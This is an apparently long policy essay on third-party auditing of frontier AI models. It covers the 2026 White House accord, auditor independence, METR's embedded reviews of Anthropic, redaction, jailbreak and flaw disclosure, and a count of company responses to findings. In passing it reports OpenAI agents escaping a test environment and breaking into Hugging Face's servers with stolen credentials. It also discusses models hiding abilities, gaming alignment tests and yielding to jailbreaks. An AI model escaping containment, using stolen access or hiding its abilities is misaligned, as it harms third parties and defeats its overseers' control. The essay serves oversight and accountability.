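On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

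The accord created no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on some with a government task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

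| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

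The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The order is also odd, since a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the controls she is supposed to assess. This could work well if she uses the month to criticize the draft standards, but if she helps write them, she will later be judging her own advice.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigor. Her firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on qualifications, but the accord does leave these points open.

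### A self-regulator for AI

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed setting up an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel those who break them.

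FINRA's powers depend on the law, which generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join and puts FINRA under the supervision of a federal agency. An AI standards body without similar legal backing could publish tests and share expertise, but a developer that disliked a result could leave. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. OpenAI supports the bill. Elon Musk has suggested that companies test one another's models, which would solve the shortage of expertise but give every tester a commercial interest in the result.

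Miranda Bogen, whose report on AI assessment ranked audits by scope and independence, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behavior without standards of measurement, a way to tell the relevant outsiders about failed safety checks, a requirement that companies fix the problems that tests find, and a clear division of responsibilities. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from her organization, the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law as apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

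The accord's text meets some of Bogen's conditions. It assigns responsibilities to four groups and expects companies to fix problems, but it leaves the standards for later and gives nobody outside a company the power to require a fix. Under the Illinois Act, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but a company can comply with the Act and still have a dangerous model.

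### Requiring audits before the methods are settled

The case for requiring audits now is that a legal requirement would give auditors customers, and so a reason to hire and train people. Few companies will pay for a thorough audit if they can avoid it. As auditors do more audits, they learn which methods fail, and the better methods can become standards. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from a group that campaigns for such laws, compares AI auditors with the accounting firms that check large companies' books. It notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. The example shows that a bad audit can ruin an auditor, but also that bad audits still happen in a mature profession with detailed standards.

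New York City's experience supports the claim about capacity. By November 2024, at least 11 firms had produced audits, covering tools from 22 vendors. Some employers may also have become more cautious. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city. Because the law required publication and a common metric, Gerchick and colleagues could compare the audits and expose their faults.

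There is less evidence that demand for audits produces standards. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, yet 54 percent of the audits had at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. States are now trying to write the missing rules. According to the Transparency Coalition, California has passed one law to develop standards for auditors and another to create a public registry, and will bar unregistered people from offering or conducting AI audits. Whether the ban affects a newsroom's uninvited tests will depend on how the law defines an audit. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

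Critics of early mandates worry about false assurance, and there is good evidence of it in New York. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" even though demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of bias, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. A job seeker reading these claims might reasonably think an independent expert had ruled out discrimination.

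Cost is a weaker objection for the companies that Illinois regulates. At the top of Brundage and colleagues' range, a basic audit would cost about 0.12 percent of the revenue threshold for the Illinois requirement. More thorough audits would cost much more. Small developers could struggle to pay even for a basic one, but they are exempt. Companies may worry more about the legal consequences. The law firm Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. Similar fears seem to have discouraged employers in New York City from publishing audit results.

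Critics also fear capture, in which companies shape the rules or the auditors to suit themselves. Gerchick and colleagues cite research finding that industry lobbying shaped New York City's definition of a hiring tool and helped keep the audits from focusing on age, disability and pregnancy. Capture is a real problem for mandates, but delaying them until audit methods mature would not necessarily avoid it, because the companies with the models and the money would probably have the most influence over which methods mature.

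Many of New York's problems came from choices that had little to do with the state of auditing science. The city let employers decide whether the law covered them, kept no central collection of audits and relied on complaints to find violations. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public repository, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old reports, all of which the city could have required in 2023. The random scores and missing data were instead problems with the audits' content, because the rules allowed audits that could not answer the question they were meant to answer. *Null Compliance* concluded that nobody could tell whether the law had reduced hiring discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to see.

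The Illinois law avoids several of the city's mistakes. It covers companies based on their revenue, which is harder to dispute than how heavily a manager relies on a score, and it requires them to publish at least part of the audit whatever the result. But it could still produce weak audits if their required content remains unsettled in 2028. The White House accord has fewer protections, since a signatory could hire an inexperienced auditor, set a narrow scope and let the audit run indefinitely without breaking its promise.

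## Independence: who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

The White House accord asks companies to hire independent auditors but does not define independence. Independence depends on who selects and pays the auditor, who sets the audit's scope, who controls access, who can delay or redact what the auditor publishes, and where the auditor might work next. An auditor can be independent in some of these respects and dependent in others. The Lighthouse reporters in Amsterdam, for example, chose their own subject and designed their own tests, but relied on city staff to run them.

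### Four kinds of auditor compared

The table gives the usual position of each kind of auditor, though individual agreements vary.

| Condition | Newsrooms | Nonprofit evaluators | Government institutes | Paid firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The newsroom itself | The developer, for closed models | The government, if the developer agrees | The auditee |
| Who pays | Readers, advertisers, donors | Donors, sometimes the developer | Taxpayers | The auditee |
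| Who sets the scope | The newsroom | Evaluator and developer, by negotiation | The institute, within what the developer allows | The contract |
| Who controls access | Nobody, for public products | The developer | The developer | The auditee |
| Who can delay or cut the report | The newsroom's editors and lawyers | Often the developer | The institute, within its agreements | Often the auditee |
| Where the auditor may work next | Other newsrooms | Other evaluators or a developer | Other evaluators or a developer | The same firm, which wants the client back |

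Newsrooms look the most independent, mainly because they don't ask companies for anything the companies can refuse. An auditor who needs an unreleased model or an internal incident report has to ask the company for it, and the company can refuse if it disliked her last report. UK AISI doesn't need a fee from Anthropic, but Anthropic could still refuse to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before launch.

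Scope gets less attention than money, but Desai warns that customers can mistake a favorable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covered several dangers, and METR reviewed its sections on misalignment and automated research. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. METR put the scope of each review in its title, but someone who heard only that METR had agreed the risk was low could still have missed the disclosure about the filters.

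### When the auditee pays

Even without a bribe, the prospect of losing a client can make an auditor lenient. Suppose a firm earns $200,000 a year in profit from auditing a developer and expects to keep the client for five more years. If a harsh report makes the developer 30 percentage points more likely to leave, it costs the firm $300,000 in expected profit, which is more than the firm earns from the audit in a year. The pressure to be lenient is greater if the firm also sells the developer advice.

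Some of the best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of the readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

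Each large developer could pay into a pooled fund for AI audits, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and a separate body would hire the auditors. No auditor would then lose income by displeasing one company. The companies could still act together to pressure the fund unless a law fixed their contributions.

Anthropic's June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and make sure they have enough funding and access. Anthropic's framework also proposes rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that a company cannot choose a lenient one.

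Assigning auditors to developers matters because official approval alone doesn't stop developers from choosing lenient auditors. In an essay also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that either a government agency or private organizations could do the testing, with the government authorizing and inspecting the private ones. If a developer could choose among ten authorized organizations, it would have a reason to pick the most lenient, which would give the other nine a reason to become more lenient too.

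Rating evaluators by how many faults they find would give them a reason to exaggerate. Repeating a sample of each evaluator's tests, as in Gujarat, would be fairer, but a judgment about whether a model might deceive its developer is much harder to recheck than a measurement of smoke from a chimney. Evaluators are also in short supply, and assigning them at random won't change much if only three or four groups can do the work and all of them know the developers well.

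Disclosure is easier and could start at once. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they begin work, document how they handle conflicts and submit to independent quality review. This helps readers decide how far to trust a finding, though the auditor still has the same reasons to be lenient.

A cooling-off period bars an auditor from working for the auditee for some time after the audit. Under a version of this rule in US law, an accounting firm cannot audit a listed company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit while at the firm within the previous year.

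AI evaluation has no equivalent, and its specialists often change employers. In 2025 Tomek Korbak worked at UK AISI and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research, both of which test OpenAI's models. By 2026 both worked at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either was lenient with the company, and developers benefit from hiring people who understand evaluation. But an evaluator who hopes for a better-paid job at a developer has a reason not to antagonize it. A long ban on such moves could deter the few available specialists from evaluation altogether, so a fairly short one seems more realistic.

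### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has slowed down, so he proposed that each leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for its rivals.

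According to Krywko, evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding only because it was unfavorable.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. It named SecureBio and Accenture, the consulting firm that had helped to build Rotterdam's welfare model, as other evaluators. Its conditions for independence were that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The condition on operational dependence is hard to reconcile with embedding evaluators in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*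 (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the METR team with equipment and workspace, so the team needs Anthropic's cooperation to do its work.

The mathematician Maurice Chiodo thinks embedded auditors will gradually stop being outsiders. He told Krywko that they get a badge and a desk and enjoy staff drinks on Fridays, until the employees "become almost your friends" and are hard to criticize. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", in which auditors come to share the outlook of the people they audit without any bribe or threat.

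Chiodo also says that auditors "need access to people, primarily". He is probably right on both points, which makes the problem hard to solve, because the conversations that let an auditor understand a company also lead her to like the people who work there. An evaluation group could rotate people through the company every few months, or have colleagues who have never worked there write the final judgment. Either would reduce the risk of capture but lose some of the understanding that embedding is meant to provide.

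The objections to redaction are about who decides what to redact. Chiodo said that a company whose first proposal reserves the right to withhold material has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since even a hostile auditor would have to keep some details of a biological test secret. Edwards is more persuasive when she says she expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and the word "proprietary" is broad enough to allow that. For example, the share of dangerous actions that a company's monitoring misses could be both a trade secret and an embarrassment. Amodei's rule doesn't allow embarrassment as a reason to redact it, but Anthropic would decide which reason applied.

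A harsher critic, Gyges (2026), doubts in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is independent enough. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules like those for accountants would probably force METR to recuse itself. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

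The record does not support Gyges's further suggestion that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated version, with an account of the differences, which a captured evaluator would hardly have done.

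The objection about revocable authority is still sound, and METR's good conduct doesn't resolve it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A law could remove a company's power to end an evaluator's access. Amodei (2026) moved in that direction in November, when he included embedded evaluators in the principles for AI legislation he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

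### METR's October review of Anthropic

METR has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports under several sets of terms, so it is possible to compare what readers could learn under each. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews with staff. The review METR published on October 20, 2026 had a much narrower basis.

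It covered the misalignment section of the August risk report, which asks whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February. It argued, among other things, that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent much of the harm.

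For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. They had agreed to the job before Anthropic announced its new access terms. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it entirely, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions.

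Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because their conclusion rests mainly on limited capabilities, it needs to be checked again whenever a more capable model arrives.

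METR's reviewers also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Anthropic did not cut anything from METR's review, but readers can't see the examples, so they can't judge whether these were rare slips or signs of a serious gap.

The unused veto is also a weakness, because a reviewer who knows that a company can block her report may soften it before the company sees a draft. METR's assurance that it changed no conclusions during Anthropic's check is useful, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that METR was cautious earlier. With a veto in place, readers also can't tell how many critical reviews were never published, much as job seekers in New York City can't tell how many employers paid for a hiring audit and then kept it private.

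### Better access and heavier redaction

Two METR reports from November 5 show that, under the newer terms, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) retained METR's critical conclusions. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

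METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

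The deeper access therefore produced a better-informed judgment that readers were less able to check. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since rivals would want to know the methods that speed up its research. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain. That uncertainty makes it more important for readers to see the evidence themselves.

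Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this kind of secrecy also holds back the field. The field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardized claims about this risk that an auditor could verify. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do so. In her view, people cannot develop safety standards if they must rely on judgments they can't examine. Her argument applies less to an auditor checking a simple fact, such as whether a company ran a promised test, because the method for checking that is not in dispute.

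Evaluators can work inside a company without having their findings heavily redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the misalignment risks of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The speed of a company's research is probably more commercially sensitive than the behavior of its agents.

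METR's right to describe what is missing is better than cutting material without telling readers, and other evaluators should ask for it. It would also help if someone other than the company settled disputes over redactions. A regulator, or a second evaluator under the same confidentiality terms, could read the full report and say whether each cut met the agreed criteria. Redactions could also expire, because a training method that is valuable now may be common knowledge in two years.

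### OpenAI's dismissals and contact with METR

Auditors who rely on conversations with employees also need those employees to feel safe talking. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and the two sides describe the circumstances very differently.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that the company gave him no more details.

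Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had weakened a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety.

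OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company may reasonably discipline someone who passes on secrets without permission, even to an evaluator it has invited in, and it may have good reasons for not publishing the details. But the effect on an audit may be similar either way. If employees do not know which conversations with METR are safe, some will say less, and the evaluator cannot tell how much they leave out. A company could reduce this problem by writing down in advance what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to fire anyone for an honest mistake within those rules.

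### The press has ties too

Some newsrooms do business with the AI companies they cover. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in 2023, and the *Financial Times* and News Corp made deals with OpenAI in 2024. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, which gives it an interest in results that make the company look bad. Most large newsrooms keep their reporters apart from the people who negotiate such deals. Newsrooms should still disclose a deal or lawsuit in any audit of the company involved, as they would expect an evaluator to do.

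A subtler problem affects newsrooms without any such ties. Editors want striking results, and "chatbot answers most questions correctly" is a weak headline. Suppose a newsroom runs ten small tests, each with a 5 percent chance of producing an alarming result by luck alone. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent

If the newsroom publishes only that test, its readers see an accurate report of a misleading result, even if nobody lied or took money.

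Journalists can guard against reporting only alarming results by deciding, before they see the answers, that they will publish them, and by listing the other tests they ran. Proof News, for instance, released every answer from its election test, including the good ones. Newsrooms sometimes publish reassuring results, as NPR did with its propaganda test, but readers can't tell how many similar tests other newsrooms ran and dropped.

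## What happens after an audit finds a problem

An auditor who finds a serious fault in a chatbot has to tell the company. The company then has to confirm the fault, fix it and check that the fix works, and at some point the auditor or the company tells the public. Security researchers and software companies have followed roughly this process for decades and call it coordinated vulnerability disclosure. AI companies have no settled version of it, and they rarely document publicly when an outsider's finding led them to change something.

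### How software companies learn of flaws

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a repeating process in which the people who know about a flaw decide what to do about it and who else needs to know, until no one else needs to be told and no further action is needed.

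A researcher normally reports a flaw to the company that makes the software and turns to a coordinator if she needs help. *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how one coordinator, CERT/CC, handles these reports. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy. If it takes the case, it tries to contact the company and plans to publish a notice 45 days after the first attempt, unless it negotiates another date with the researcher. Because the 45 days start with the attempt, the company can't delay publication by ignoring the message.

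The delay before auditors publish a flaw is called an embargo. It has an end date because a company might not fix the flaw if it never expected publication.

In late 2023, a team of researchers found that GPT-3.5, when asked to repeat certain words a thousand times, would eventually switch to incoherent text containing personal information from its training data, such as parts of names, phone numbers and email addresses. According to OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), a repost of a *Wired* article, the researchers worked with OpenAI to make sure the company had fixed the flaw before the team revealed it.

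### Confirming the fault and testing the fix

An ordinary software bug usually reappears when someone repeats the same steps, but a chatbot's answers to the same question vary. A company that tries the auditor's question once and gets a good answer therefore hasn't disproved the finding. The auditor needs to report how many times she tried the question, how often the fault appeared, and which product she used.

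Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot for a state's voter registration deadline 100 times and gets 20 wrong answers. The company announces a fix, and the auditor asks another 100 times and gets no wrong answers. If the true error rate were now 3 percent, the chance of seeing no errors would be only about 5 percent (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 3 percent, but not that it is zero.

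This retest would be weak if the auditor used only the wording she had sent to the company, because the company might have corrected only the answer to that one question. She could hold back some differently worded questions and use them after the fix. She should also ask about other states and check whether the chatbot has stopped answering questions about elections.

A fix may reach only some of a model's users. Anthropic's pop-up directing people to a voting guide, for example, did not appear for those who used Claude through the API. With an open model, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

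### Flaws that several models share

A phrase that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. Shayne Longpre, who led the safe harbor proposal, and a larger team addressed this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), they call such flaws "transferable" because models with similar training data or designs can share weaknesses. The current ways of reporting a flaw don't ensure a fix. Longpre said people either email it discreetly to one developer and never hear of it again, or post it on social media to shame the company.

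Besides a safe harbor for testers, the team proposed a standard report form and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The form would give developers what they need to reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency, and people who report flaws would agree to rules such as doing no harm to users. The center would be a public clearinghouse recording known flaws and what each developer has done about them. This would bring some public accountability, since outsiders could see which developers had not fixed a flaw.

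*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while a form from MITRE, an American nonprofit, had 53. Most systems asked only for the model's name or left further details to an open text box, although developers said they also needed to know the version and how the reporter had accessed the model. The survey found little evidence that developers make reports public or share them with competitors. A developer may have a commercial reason to withhold reports, because warning a rival would give up an advantage.

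FLARE-AI is also the name of the researchers' free tool for sending one report to many recipients. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess. If it involves such material, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of taking a report. Otherwise the reporter fills in at least six fields and chooses recipients from the developers, security agencies and databases that the tool suggests. The tool doesn't store reports centrally, which reduces the risk that attackers will steal a collection of reports on unfixed flaws.

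The flaw-reporting tool could save a conscientious reporter a lot of work. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that notifying a dozen organizations separately could take a day or more. But when they released the tool in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. It also can't make a recipient read a report or act on it.

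Shared flaws complicate the embargo too. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists as a known trouble spot flaws that affect several companies with incompatible disclosure policies. If five developers share a flaw and four fix it within a month, publishing the details exposes the fifth developer's users, but waiting lets that developer decide when everyone else learns of the problem. A fixed deadline prevents the developer from delaying publication indefinitely, though its users may still be unprotected when the deadline arrives.

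### Why reports stall

In October 2025 the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He attached evidence, with the dangerous details removed, that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

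Knowing people at the companies helps auditors, but it doesn't ensure that the companies fix the problems auditors find. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several leading developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that the developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetable for fixes, and don't guarantee that they will act on any particular finding.

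Researchers found that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete ways to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, both companies ran programs that paid for reports but required a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement barred participants from discussing even fixed jailbreaks outside the program without the company's consent. It was also unclear whether a participant could warn another developer whose model had the same flaw.

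The companies grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria. They have a reason to grade leniently, since each serious jailbreak undercuts their safety claims. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a company may fear acknowledging a report at all, because a written record of a known risk could help someone sue it for negligence. This motive is plausible, but they offer no case in which it explains a company's silence, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company was silent for this reason or because its safety team was overworked.

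Google leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure program for a different reason. It says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a method of attack. They also dispute that fixes require such long-term work, because some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

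They want an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks by one published set of criteria, notify every affected developer at once, and publish how long each takes to fix them. They find jailbreaks themselves, so they would benefit from such a body. But their complaint about missing channels is consistent with the FLARE-AI survey, to which staff from several AI companies contributed.

### The Belfer Center's count

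*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on November 18, 2026, is the largest attempt to find out whether companies act on outside findings. Stephen Casper wrote it with three colleagues. He also led the paper arguing that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits.

The researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Many were neutral or favorable, so the researchers selected those describing a problem with an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own published safety frameworks. They then looked for public evidence that a company or policymaker had responded.

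| What the researchers counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings they could track | 211 | 19% of all 1,120 findings |
| Findings that met their criteria for significant risk | 179 | 16% of all 1,120 findings |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 | 86.0% of 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with such a response | 25 | 14.0% of 179 |
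| Trackable findings with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19% of 211 |
| Trackable findings that led to binding policy action | 1 | 0.5% of 211 |

The 86 percent figure depends heavily on how the study defined a response. The company had to make a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to document the change publicly and explicitly credit the finding. The study therefore counted no response if a company fixed a fault without telling anyone, or announced a new filter without mentioning the evaluator whose work prompted it.

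Companies therefore responded to at least 14 percent of the significant-risk findings, but the study can't show how many more they fixed without saying so. If they had fixed half of the other 154, the true share would be 57 percent. Companies have ordinary reasons not to give credit. Several evaluators may have reported the same weakness, or the company's staff may have found it first. Retraining a model may also remove a fault that no one set out to fix.

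Other features of the count could make the figure too low or too high. A finding published in August 2026 had less than four months to produce a public response before the study appeared. Evaluators may also have reported some faults privately before a release and never published them once the company had fixed them. On the other hand, the changes documented in some of the 25 responses may not have solved the problem. The researchers also had to judge which responses were proportionate to the risk, and others might judge differently.

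The study supports only the conclusion that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has acted on a serious finding, so the headline "AI companies ignore 86 percent of safety warnings" would be wrong. This matters because a customer deciding whether to use a model, or an evaluator deciding what to retest, can't rely on a fix they can't find out about.

### What publicity can do

If a private report gets no answer, an auditor can publish the findings. But a change that follows publication may have had another cause. AI assistants did better in the BBC's second news test than in its first, and bad publicity may have contributed, but the companies were also updating their products between the tests and might have made the same improvements anyway.

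A company's own account can help show whether outside scrutiny caused a change. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A US senator, Josh Hawley, announced an investigation the day after the report. The reporters' questions very probably caused the change to the document, but only a test of the product could show whether the chatbots then behaved differently.

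Government pressure can have similar effects. In 2026 the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly because of the model's hacking abilities and an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic afterwards opened a reporting program for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Anyone can submit a report without a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure explains why this program is so much more open than the one for biological and chemical weapons. The timing is consistent with that, but the programs may also differ because hacking has a long tradition of open disclosure and because a published recipe for a pathogen could do more lasting harm.

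Comparing companies can give better evidence of cause than following one company over time. In 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested face-analysis software from the three companies named in the earlier Gender Shades study, and also tested software from two companies it hadn't named. All three named companies had reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, and each now made fewer of these errors than either of the other two. This suggests that naming companies made a difference, though nobody had measured the other two at the time of the first study.

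Publicity also works unevenly. Proof News found no improvement in three companies' models a few weeks after its first election test. A striking screenshot may get a faster reaction than a slightly raised error rate that harms many more people. A small evaluator may get no press coverage.

### Duties to respond in other industries

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluation organizations with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, modeled on those industries, could make AI companies respond more consistently to the risks evaluators find.

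American rules in other industries provide examples of such duties. A nuclear plant operator that receives a notice of violation normally has to reply in writing with the reason for the violation, the steps it has taken and the date by which it will comply. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell the government within five working days, repair the cars for free and report every quarter on how many it has fixed. When the Food and Drug Administration sends a drugmaker a warning letter, it asks for a reply within 15 working days, and it doesn't close the case until it has verified the corrections. It can also order a recall of dangerous food if the seller refuses to act.

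In finance, government-backed inspectors review the firms that audit listed companies. They keep their criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months. As a penalty, they publish any criticisms the firm hasn't dealt with by then. A similar rule for AI could give developers time to fix a fault and show that the fix works before the fault becomes public.

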